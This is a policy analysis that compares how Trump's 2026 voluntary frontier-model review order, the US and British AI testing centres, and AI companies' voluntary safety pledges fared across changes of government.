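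The dates weaken that explanation. Biden left the order alone for almost two years before Congress backed the inventories, the period when he revoked most of the Trump orders he disliked. The duty to issue guidance also didn't ensure that it came on time. The guidance was due in September 2021, and the budget office issued it, as M-24-10, two and a half years late. A simpler explanation for the early years is that neither party objected to the order. It resembled the routine orders in the previous section's example, which a hostile president rarely revokes.

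Differences in the underlying statutes may help explain why some parts of Order 14110 fared better than others after Trump revoked it in 2025. He could revoke the order that prompted Biden's memorandum on federal AI use, but he could not cancel the budget office's legal duty to have guidance, and he asked for a revision. The two laws on federal use require officials to act, while the Defense Production Act, which supported other parts of the order, only permits the president to act. The parts backed by a mandatory law fared better, but this is suggestive at best, because there are few parts to compare and the contentious ones all relied on the same kind of law. Order 13960's survival after January 2025 is not evidence for this explanation, since Trump had signed that order himself.

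### The return of government review

For over a year after the revocation, Trump's policy was to remove restrictions on AI developers. In December 2025, he extended this policy to the states by signing an order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of a new model, Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. The announcement alarmed officials in Washington, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). By early May the Office of the National Cyber Director had held two meetings with industry about such models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the office was also discussing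 a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests on AI used by federal, state and local governments.

Trump called off the first planned signing of the order in May, when technology executives had already gathered at the White House (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order*, 2026). He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and feared it would get in the way of America's lead over China (CBS News, *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*). An earlier outline had included a request that companies provide 90 days of access before public release, Defense One (2026) reported, and the final text reduced this to 30 days. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow product releases (EDUCAUSE, *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, 2026).

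Trump signed the shorter version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. As set out in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it works in four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic espionage and protects military networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its civilian counterpart in defence, develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other cyber tasks.
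2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines what counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days therefore come before release to the partners, and the public may get the model later still.

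In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects to what she reads as a double role for the NSA's director, who both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Because the standard is secret, she argues, outsiders cannot catch mistakes. She proposes that the Pentagon bring in federally funded research centres as independent assessors and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. This would take extra time and money, but she considers that manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and Pentagon contracts.

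The order gives officials no power to block a release. A developer can decline to take part, and one that does can release its model after 30 days whatever officials have found. Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. This wording does not rule out licensing under other legal authority, although Defense One described the order as forbidding agencies to impose it.

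Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used another source of authority to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including that of its own foreign employees. It lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, according to DW. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these events made the programme "'voluntary' in name only". The Center is an advocacy group strongly opposed to Trump, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its inference about OpenAI is plausible, though OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay anyway. If companies comply mainly because they fear export controls, their cooperation depends on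 how willing current officials are to use those controls, and a later administration could change that without amending the order.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The order left most of the practical rules to a voluntary framework due within 60 days. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that a White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been ready by the deadline, but would not describe it. The next day, officials went through it with selected companies. The officials had no plans to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

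The known details come from people at those briefings, who told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During a review, the government must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log their access. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that in August the White House was still deciding what NIST and CISA would do. It also notes that excluding open models will be harder to defend if their cyber abilities approach those of closed ones.

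Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from left and right had asked the White House in September to publish the framework. She argued that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

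Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether the policy lasts. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that classification gives the government some freedom to widen or narrow its reviews without public notice. Officials could raise the threshold until no model met it without changing the text of the order, and outsiders might never find out.

### The two orders compared

| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
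|---|---|---|
| Obligation on developers | Mandatory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Published threshold of computing power | Classified test of cyber ability; closed models only, according to briefings |
| What developers provide | Information about training, security and test results | The model itself, for up to 30 days |
| Dangers | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence, self-replication | Cyberattacks |
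| Lead agency | Commerce | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with NIST consulted |
| Large computing clusters and foreign cloud customers | Reports required or planned | Nothing |
| Government's own cyber defence | Pilot projects to find software flaws with AI | A clearinghouse that coordinates the search for flaws and their repair |
| Power to block release | None | None |

Order 14409 is stronger than Biden's order in one respect, because officials with access to a model can run their own tests instead of relying on a company's account of its results. In most other respects it is narrower, and a company can refuse to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order, but describes a shift from AI safety, such as whether systems act on human values, to security against threats like cyberattacks.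 The report warns of gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. The order also provides no new funding, and the Treasury had made no specific budget request for the clearinghouse for 2027.

Trump's order therefore did not restore Biden's policy. Some form of government review returned after a sixteen-month gap, but the duty to report on biological risks and self-replication was not reinstated, and nothing replaced the reports on computing clusters.

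### Lasting support or a new danger?

Review may have returned because it had lasting support inside the government, and officials kept the policy alive until they could bring it back. There is some evidence for this. The Congressional Research Service mentions agreements that gave NIST access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. On 5 May 2026, four weeks before Trump signed the order, Commerce announced similar testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The government thus had staff and working relationships to build on. These agreements also make it doubtful that the June order was the administration's "first direct engagement" with testing before release, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called it.

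But if the old institutions had driven the change, they would probably have gained from it. Instead, the order put the Treasury and the security agencies in charge and gave NIST a consulting role. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the White House also issued a directive curbing Commerce's AI testing unit, even as concern about Mythos grew. The May agreements also came after Mythos, so the same alarm may have prompted them.

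The other explanation is that new capabilities changed the president's mind, and the timing fits it better. Trump's administration went from dismissing safety measures to drafting an order within weeks of the Mythos announcement. The order's content also fits, since it covers cyber ability, the danger Mythos had made vivid, and leaves out the biological risks that Biden's order covered. The president was the same throughout, so a change of leader cannot be the cause. In terms of the pause example in the first section, the downsides of acting had stayed much the same while the expected losses from doing nothing had risen.

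It may still be too strong to say that Trump himself changed his mind. He called off the first version of the order, and the one he signed asked for a third of the access in the earlier outline, although *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the order as a sharp break. His officials seem to have been more alarmed than he was. Mythos probably explains why review returned in 2026 and why it covers only cyberattacks, while the surviving staff and agreements explain, at most, how the government could act so quickly. Industry pressure probably explains the 30 days.

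That makes Order 14409 vulnerable. A later president can revoke it as quickly as Trump revoked Order 14110, and this president could lose interest if companies fix the flaws that models like Mythos expose. If review continues after concern has faded, the case for lasting institutional support will be much stronger than it was in 2026.

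## Government AI testing centres in the United States and Britain

In November 2023 the British and American governments each announced an AI Safety Institute, whose technical staff would test frontier models for dangerous abilities. Keir Starmer's Labour government replaced Rishi Sunak's Conservative one in July 2024, and Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden in January 2025. Each new government kept its institute but dropped the word "safety" from its name.

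No statute created either office. The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the American one is part of NIST, the standards body inside the Commerce Department. In both countries the responsible cabinet member can rename or redirect the office without a vote in the legislature. Yet by 2026 the British institute had several times as much money as the American one and was publishing its findings. The American one had lost two directors in four months, and the administration had restricted what it could publish. The two have much the same legal form, so something else must explain the difference.

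### Three names for the American centre

Biden's 2023 executive order gave NIST a list of tasks but did not mention an institute. The Commerce Department set up the American institute to do the work, although Axios credits the order with establishing it. When Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the institute lost some of its assignments but survived because its existence depended on the department's general powers.

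Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had chosen Elizabeth Kelly, one of Biden's economic advisers, as the institute's first director, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Kelly left in February 2025, about two weeks after Trump's inauguration. On 3 June, Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST (2025), CAISI would stay within the agency and serve as the AI industry's main contact in the federal government for testing and joint research.

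Biden's institute had worked on risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. The new mission drops individual rights. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's current home page, lists "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It does not list loss of control over an AI system, although the page's words "such as" leave room for it. The centre must now also compare American systems with foreign ones, search foreign ones for hidden back doors, and guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

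That last task fits badly with testing, because an office that speaks up for American developers abroad has some reason to avoid embarrassing them at home. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that some members of Congress had discussed moving the centre to another department, such as Energy, because Commerce's main purpose is economic growth.

The centre got its third name in autumn 2026, when CAISI became CAISSI. Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported. Unlike Lutnick's renaming, this one left the centre's job mostly unchanged, and the sentence that defines its purpose is almost the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

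### The testing agreements grew

In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let its staff test their models before and after release. Both agreements survived the change of president, and in May 2026 a Commerce spokesperson told Axios that they were "ongoing" with updated terms. The new terms reflected Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI action plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In the same document, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models the public had not yet seen.

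Developers often give the centre a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. The normal version refuses many dangerous requests, which makes it hard to tell whether the model lacks an ability or the safeguards are blocking it. Testing this version shows what an attacker could do after bypassing the safeguards or stealing the model. Experts from other agencies take part through a task force that the Biden administration set up in November 2024. The 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified facilities.

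So the original institute's main activity expanded under a president who had revoked the order behind the institute. Both sides wanted this because the government learned what unreleased models could do, and the companies got free expert testing and one federal office to deal with. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the May agreements and said the centre was the right home for such work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*.

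The agreements are voluntary, and no law requires a company to act on what the centre finds. The figure of 40 does not measure how thorough the tests were or whether any changed a product. Later in May the Commerce Department removed the description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reported, though testing continued.

### A small budget from the start

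The centre received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in 2024 and 2025, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The 2024 fiscal year fell entirely under Biden, so Trump inherited a poorly funded institute. He did not cut its budget in cash terms, but the number and difficulty of the models it had to test rose sharply. A federal technology fund lent the centre a further $10 million, spread over two years, which brought the total for 2026 to about $15 million.

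Britain spends far more than the United States on its AI testing centre. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put the American centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer, which counted the loan, reported that the British institute had almost six times the American funding and more than three times the staff. Its funding comparison implies a British budget of a little under $90 million, roughly in line with the ABC News figure.

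Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in July 2026 that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said that people who can evaluate frontier models could easily earn more in the private sector. On $15 million a year, the centre can afford only a small group of them, so losing two or three matters a great deal.

### Two directors and fewer reports

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the centre, but he was out after four days. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department had selected Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing onboarding. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* attributed Burns's removal to his ties to Anthropic, which was on bad terms with the administration. Transformer reported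 that the White House had stepped in to remove him, partly for the same reason.

Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head. On 8 November, ABC News reported that the centre still had no permanent director. Raman also runs the rest of NIST, so the centre has had no senior official whose only job is to argue for it.

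The halt in publication probably matters more to outsiders. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint test results on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials on 30 June to ask that publication resume. He argued that open findings help American researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. His letter is printed in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

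The halt was partial. On 17 July the centre published NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese model that anyone can download. It found that the model was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model released six months earlier, and that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. Later that month the centre and the British institute published a preliminary assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. But in late November the GLM-5.2 report was still the news item on the centre's home page.

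In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna complained that the centre's reports on Chinese models no longer included findings on propaganda and censorship (Khanna, 2026). Under Trump's action plan, the centre was supposed to study both and publish the results "as appropriate".

Testing centres have good reasons to keep some results private. A detailed account of how testers got a model to write an attack could help other people do the same, and a developer can fix a flaw without a public report. These reasons hardly apply to censorship in a Chinese chatbot, and they do not require officials to withhold general conclusions, such as whether a model crossed a danger threshold. If officials withhold those conclusions, the public has to rely on the company's own account or on the British centre's findings.

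### Closer to the White House

In October 2026 the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. They would answer to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

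Critics fear that this will make the centre lose its independence. They warn that White House staff could soften or suppress findings about a company the president likes or dislikes. Such interference would be harder to detect under an informal arrangement, because no published document sets out who can change a report. The removal of Burns and the halt in publication have already shown that political officials are willing to interfere.

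The other reading is that the centre will gain influence, and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with Commerce had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where AI decisions are made. Events in June support this reading, because they suggest the centre had little influence to lose by moving. It appears to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government imposed export controls on it, but Transformer found that the results had little effect on the decision. The Treasury secretary, the president's chief of staff and several business leaders had more influence.

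Both readings could be right, since White House officials can have more say over decisions while telling the public less. By early November the drawbacks were easier to see than the benefits, as the centre had no permanent director, its annual budget had not grown and it had not resumed regular publication. A decision to delay or change a model because of the centre's findings would be good evidence of influence, but outsiders might not learn of that decision if the tests were classified.

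The centre also had limited independence to begin with. It had always answered to the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee, and no law gave its director a fixed term or a right to publish.

### How staff carry on a policy, and how governments remove them

Career officials and employees can keep a policy going after the people who made it leave. They know how to run the tests and whom to call at each company, and a new government that wants results quickly will find it easier to use them than to start again. The clearest example at the American centre is Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment work at OpenAI. Raimondo made him head of AI safety in 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, and he still held the post in July 2026, according to Transformer. Two people familiar with the centre said it was testing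 and researching frontier models as it had under Biden.

US law gives many such people some protection from dismissal. To dismiss a career official who has finished probation, an agency must normally give 30 days' written notice with reasons, allow a reply, and defend the decision if the official appeals. But these rules don't protect the official's work. A manager can reassign an official or tell them to stop publishing, and the official usually cannot appeal. The American centre continued its tests, but its reports became rare.

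New offices are especially vulnerable to dismissals because their staff are new. Most federal employees serve a probationary period of one year, and some serve two, during which their agency can dismiss them quickly and they have few grounds for appeal. The institute was little more than a year old when Trump took office. In February 2025, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees and that the institute would be among the hardest hit. These reports described a plan and do not show how many of the institute's staff left, but it kept enough to continue testing. In April, Trump introduced a rule under which probationary employees across the government lose their jobs when the period ends unless their agency certifies that keeping them serves the public interest.

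Reclassification removes job protections from staff who already have them. In October 2020 Trump created a category called Schedule F for career posts that influence policy. Biden abolished it in January 2021, and Trump revived it four years later as Schedule Policy/Career. Officials in these posts formally remain career staff but cannot appeal a dismissal in the usual way. The government's personnel office expected the category to cover about 50,000 posts. Khanna's complaints about the centre do not include reclassification. Researchers who run tests may fall outside the category, but senior staff who advise on whether a model is safe to release could more easily be described as influencing policy.

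A centre can lose staff without dismissing anyone if they are seconded, or temporarily transferred, to another office. The move of three officials to the White House would take experienced people away from the centre, although they might use their experience to more effect in their new posts. If they do not return, the loss to the centre will be the same as if they had quit.

Resignation is the simplest way for a centre to lose staff, and a government can encourage it without firing anyone. Kelly and Fall both resigned, and ABC News reported other departures without giving a number. Researchers at the centre can usually earn more at the companies whose models they test. Some accept lower pay because they expect to influence decisions or publish, and they have less reason to stay if they can do neither. It is hard to prove that this caused any particular departure.

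Kratsios wants to recruit experts for "tours of duty", short periods in government before they return to other jobs. This would attract people who would never take a permanent post, and it would keep the centre's skills up to date. But a hostile government could also empty the centre within a few years by not replacing the people who leave. The staff best at testing the latest models may therefore be the least likely to remain after a change of president.

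### Attempts to write the American centre into law

Members of both parties in Congress have tried for years to establish the centre in law. In 2024 the House science committee approved a bill to create a federal centre for AI research and evaluation, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*, but the bill did not become law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had helped lead a bipartisan task force that recommended making the centre permanent, returned to the idea in 2026 (MeriTalk reported his plans). The committee said it approved his AI Security and Innovation Act by 29 votes to none in June.

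The bill text published by the House Science Committee (2026) would require the Commerce Secretary to establish the centre within NIST no later than 60 days after the bill becomes law. The centre would be renamed again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must appropriate the money separately. Obernolte thought the centre needed closer to $100 million and offered an amendment to that effect, but withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit on how many specialist technical experts the centre could hire.

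A Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, would create a similar centre and extend NIST's power to hire such experts until 2035, according to congress.wiki (2026).

A statute requiring the centre to exist would prevent a Commerce Secretary from closing it, though nobody has tried to. It might also help with hiring, since people are more willing to join an office that is likely to exist in three years. But it would not have kept Burns in his job, stopped the move of staff to the White House or kept the reports public. To prevent those changes, Congress would have to require the centre to publish its reports, or give the director a fixed term and protection from dismissal. Those provisions would be harder to pass, and a president might challenge limits on dismissal in court.

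### Britain from Sunak to Starmer

In April 2023, Sunak's government committed £100 million to a new taskforce on advanced AI models, and in June it appointed Ian Hogarth as chair. Hogarth, a technology investor who had warned publicly about a race to build superhuman AI, recruited researchers from the leading AI companies, and the government paid well above the usual civil service rates to get them. Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November. The government said then that it would hold annual funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade if the need continued, but later governments did not have to keep this promise.

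Labour mostly kept it, and the institute's budget settled at about £66 million a year. Labour already agreed with the institute's purpose, and the institute was much cheaper than some other Conservative plans for AI, which Labour did not feel bound to keep. In August 2024, a month after taking office, Labour shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh that it later revived.

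In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the science secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said security had been its focus from the start. This was largely true of its testing, although its founding documents had also covered harms to society. The change therefore narrowed the institute's scope slightly, and by less than the American renaming did four months later. It also shows that the word "safety" could fall out of favour under a centre-left government.

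The institute kept its staff and their access to ministers. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI in July 2026, according to Transformer. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, became interim director. The institute also kept publishing, releasing a long report on trends in frontier models in December 2025. In July 2026 it worked with the American centre on assessing Kimi K3.

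Transformer also compared the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their 2026 models. These listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none credited to the American centre. The comparison suggests that Britain's extra money and staff led to better testing, but it may understate the American centre's work, because the companies might not have been free to mention any flaws it found during classified work.

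Legislation went much less well. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It repeated the aim in vaguer terms in that July's King's Speech, which set out the new government's plans for Parliament. In November Kyle said that a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. The government then delayed the bill. British newspapers reported in early 2025 that ministers wanted to stay close to the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. In July 2026 the institute still had no direct regulatory powers.

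The British institute survived a change of governing party, but the incoming party's promise to give it legal force stalled. Developers can still refuse it access to a model. The institute's bargaining power comes from the quality of its work, its ties to the intelligence agencies and the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government.

### Why the two institutes fared differently

| | American centre | British institute |
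|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | The Commerce Secretary, and in practice the White House | The science secretary and the prime minister |
| Procedure | An internal decision | An internal decision |
| Time from the change of government to the new name | Four and a half months | Seven months |
| Funding in 2026 | About $15 million, including a loan | Nearly $90 million |
| Testing | Expanded | Continued |
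| Scope | Narrower on rights, wider on foreign models | Slightly narrower, with more on crime |
| Publication | Severely restricted from June 2026 | Continued |

Funding explains much of the difference in what the American and British centres can do, but the American centre stopped publishing reports because the administration told it to. Its annual budget was the same in 2026, when it received that instruction, as in 2024, when it published results on leading American models. Publishing a finished report costs little, and a better-funded centre would have had to obey the same instruction.

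Civil service rules probably explain some of the difference in leadership. In Britain, a 2010 law requires the civil service to appoint officials on merit, and officials must serve governments of any party. Ministers do not normally choose or dismiss the head of an office like the institute. This protection has limits. Liz Truss's government dismissed the Treasury's most senior official within days of taking office in 2022. The protection also does not explain why technical staff stayed, because the institute has hired many of them on fixed terms. The American technical staff also had formal protections, and enough of them remained for testing to grow.

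Agreement between the parties explains more, provided it includes the people who control the office. Labour had criticised Sunak for relying on voluntary testing, so it had good reason to keep the testers. Both parties in Congress supported the American centre, but Congress had not yet passed a law to protect it. A Republican senator could only write to the White House asking it to let the centre publish.

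The founders' choices made the British institute easier to keep. Sunak's government gave it enough money to hire well, and it gained a reputation before the election. It also concentrated on dangers that worried both parties. Raimondo's institute began with little money and was closely associated with an executive order that Trump had promised to repeal. Its later work on cyberattacks and Chinese models gave Trump's officials reasons to keep it, which may be why it kept its testers when it lost its name and its concern with rights. The founders did not fully control these choices, however, because Congress set the American budget, while a British government with a majority can fund a new office far more easily.

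The British institute's ties to the prime minister complicate the argument over the American centre's move towards the White House, because Transformer treats such access in Britain as a strength. The important difference may be that the British institute has kept publishing, so outsiders have some way to check whether access has affected its findings.

The dates also suggest that the change of president was not the only cause. Trump's officials renamed the centre within five months, but Burns was removed after fifteen months and the reports stopped after seventeen, around the time Mythos made testing important to the White House. The centre was probably safer in its first year under Trump because senior officials had little interest in it. Once its findings could affect the release of a major American model, they had a reason to control who ran it and what it published.

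Britain's record offers only limited reassurance, because Starmer's government wanted to keep the institute that Sunak's had set up. The institute has not yet operated under a government that dislikes its findings, and such a government could restrict its reports without asking Parliament.

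## Company pledges to two White Houses and at the Seoul summit

No law required developers to let the American and British centres test their models, but many had publicly promised to accept outside testing. Between 2023 and 2026, companies made three large sets of safety promises, two to American presidents and one at an international summit in Seoul.

| | Commitments to Biden's White House | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities |
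|---|---|---|---|
| Date | From July 2023 | May 2024 | 29 September 2026 |
| Signatories | 16 companies by July 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Six companies and Donald Trump |
| Main promise | Test models, secure them and report on them | Publish a safety framework, and hold back any model whose risks are too high | Check internally and externally that safety controls work |
| Deadline | None | February 2025 | None |
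| Outside monitor | None | None | Promised by Trump |

Any company could abandon these promises unilaterally, as with other public pledges. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI and judged voluntary commitments by AI laboratories to have the weakest institutional design. The ratings are one analyst's judgment, but few would dispute this one. He included the commitments because they were how the most capable models were governed in practice.

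### Eight promises to Biden

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first promises in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- have both their own staff and outsiders red-team major new models
- share information about dangers with governments and each other
- protect the weights of unreleased models
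- reward outsiders who report flaws
- develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
- study risks to society, such as discrimination
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Under the White House text, the promises last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", so they did not end when Biden left office. But the text does not specify whose regulations count. A company could argue that a European or Californian law had replaced some of its promises, and nobody was responsible for deciding whether it was right.

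The promises also covered fewer models than a casual reader might expect. In the September version, promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than the company's best model at the time. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Omitting the report was probably consistent with the pledge, although many people would have expected one.

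In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (2023), Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the companies had not said how red-team results would affect a decision to release a model. A company could therefore find a serious danger, publish the finding and release the model anyway without breaking its word. They also doubted how much force the promises would have without legislation.

### What happened when Biden left

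Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI but not the companies' promises, which he had no power to revoke. But his return to office removed the administration that had asked for those promises and might have complained if companies stopped keeping them.

Between the 2024 election and the inauguration, a reporter asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises. Only Inflection, Scale AI and Nvidia gave a fairly clear yes, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. OpenAI pointed to posts by its chief executive, Sam Altman, congratulating Trump. Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements about responsible AI, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

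About five weeks after the inauguration, Anthropic removed text about several of the commitments from its website. The text covered sharing information about AI risks and research on bias. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed the change, and TechCrunch reported it in early March 2025. Anthropic then said it remained committed to the promises, that its website still reflected its work on them, and that it would add a section showing where that work matched the promises.

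Removing the text made it harder for outsiders to compare Anthropic's practices with its promises. It did not revoke the promises, because Anthropic had announced nothing and later denied abandoning them. The company's practices largely continued. It kept its testing agreement with the American centre, still used outside red-teamers, and published a safety report of more than 100 pages with its Claude 4 models that May.

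It is hard to know how much of this work resulted from the pledge. FedScoop noted that companies might have done much of it anyway. A company that tests for cyber abilities because its customers care about them will continue under any president, but its testing is little evidence of whether it would keep a promise that had become expensive.

### How well the companies kept the first set

The most detailed check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company scored one point on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise.

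The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six highest-scoring companies, all at 60% or above, belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that shares safety practices. Early signatories also tended to score higher, which could mean that the pledge worked over time or that the most committed companies signed first.

The companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged a little over half of the available points.

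A zero may mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work but published no evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and companies have good reason to keep security details private. Some signatories barely develop models of their own, so they had few weights to protect. Apple had been a signatory for only five months when Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence.

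The study's evidence ends on 31 December 2024, before Trump's inauguration, so the scores only measure how well companies kept their promises while Biden, who had asked for them, was still in office. Even then, companies had public evidence of keeping only about half of what they had promised. If a later study found 54% again, Biden's departure would probably have made little difference.

### A deadline that outlasted its hosts

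Companies promised more in Seoul, where each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework, to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risk it could not keep below that level. The frameworks were due at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The 16 original signatories included companies from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates, and four more companies joined later.

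By the deadline, neither of the leaders who had hosted the summit was in power. Rishi Sunak had lost the British election in July 2024, and South Korea's parliament had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol in December, suspending him from office. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. Many companies still published theirs after it, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Emirati company G42, which did so in the days before the Paris summit.

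By March 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. Elon Musk's company xAI had produced only a draft. It promised a revised version within three months but did not publish it until August. France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI were among those that had missed the deadline altogether, and they faced no consequences beyond some criticism.

The fixed date probably helped, because a company that arrived in Paris without a framework would look worse than its rivals, whoever was in government in London or Seoul. The companies that signed Biden's pledges had promised mostly continuing work, with no date on which anyone would check it.

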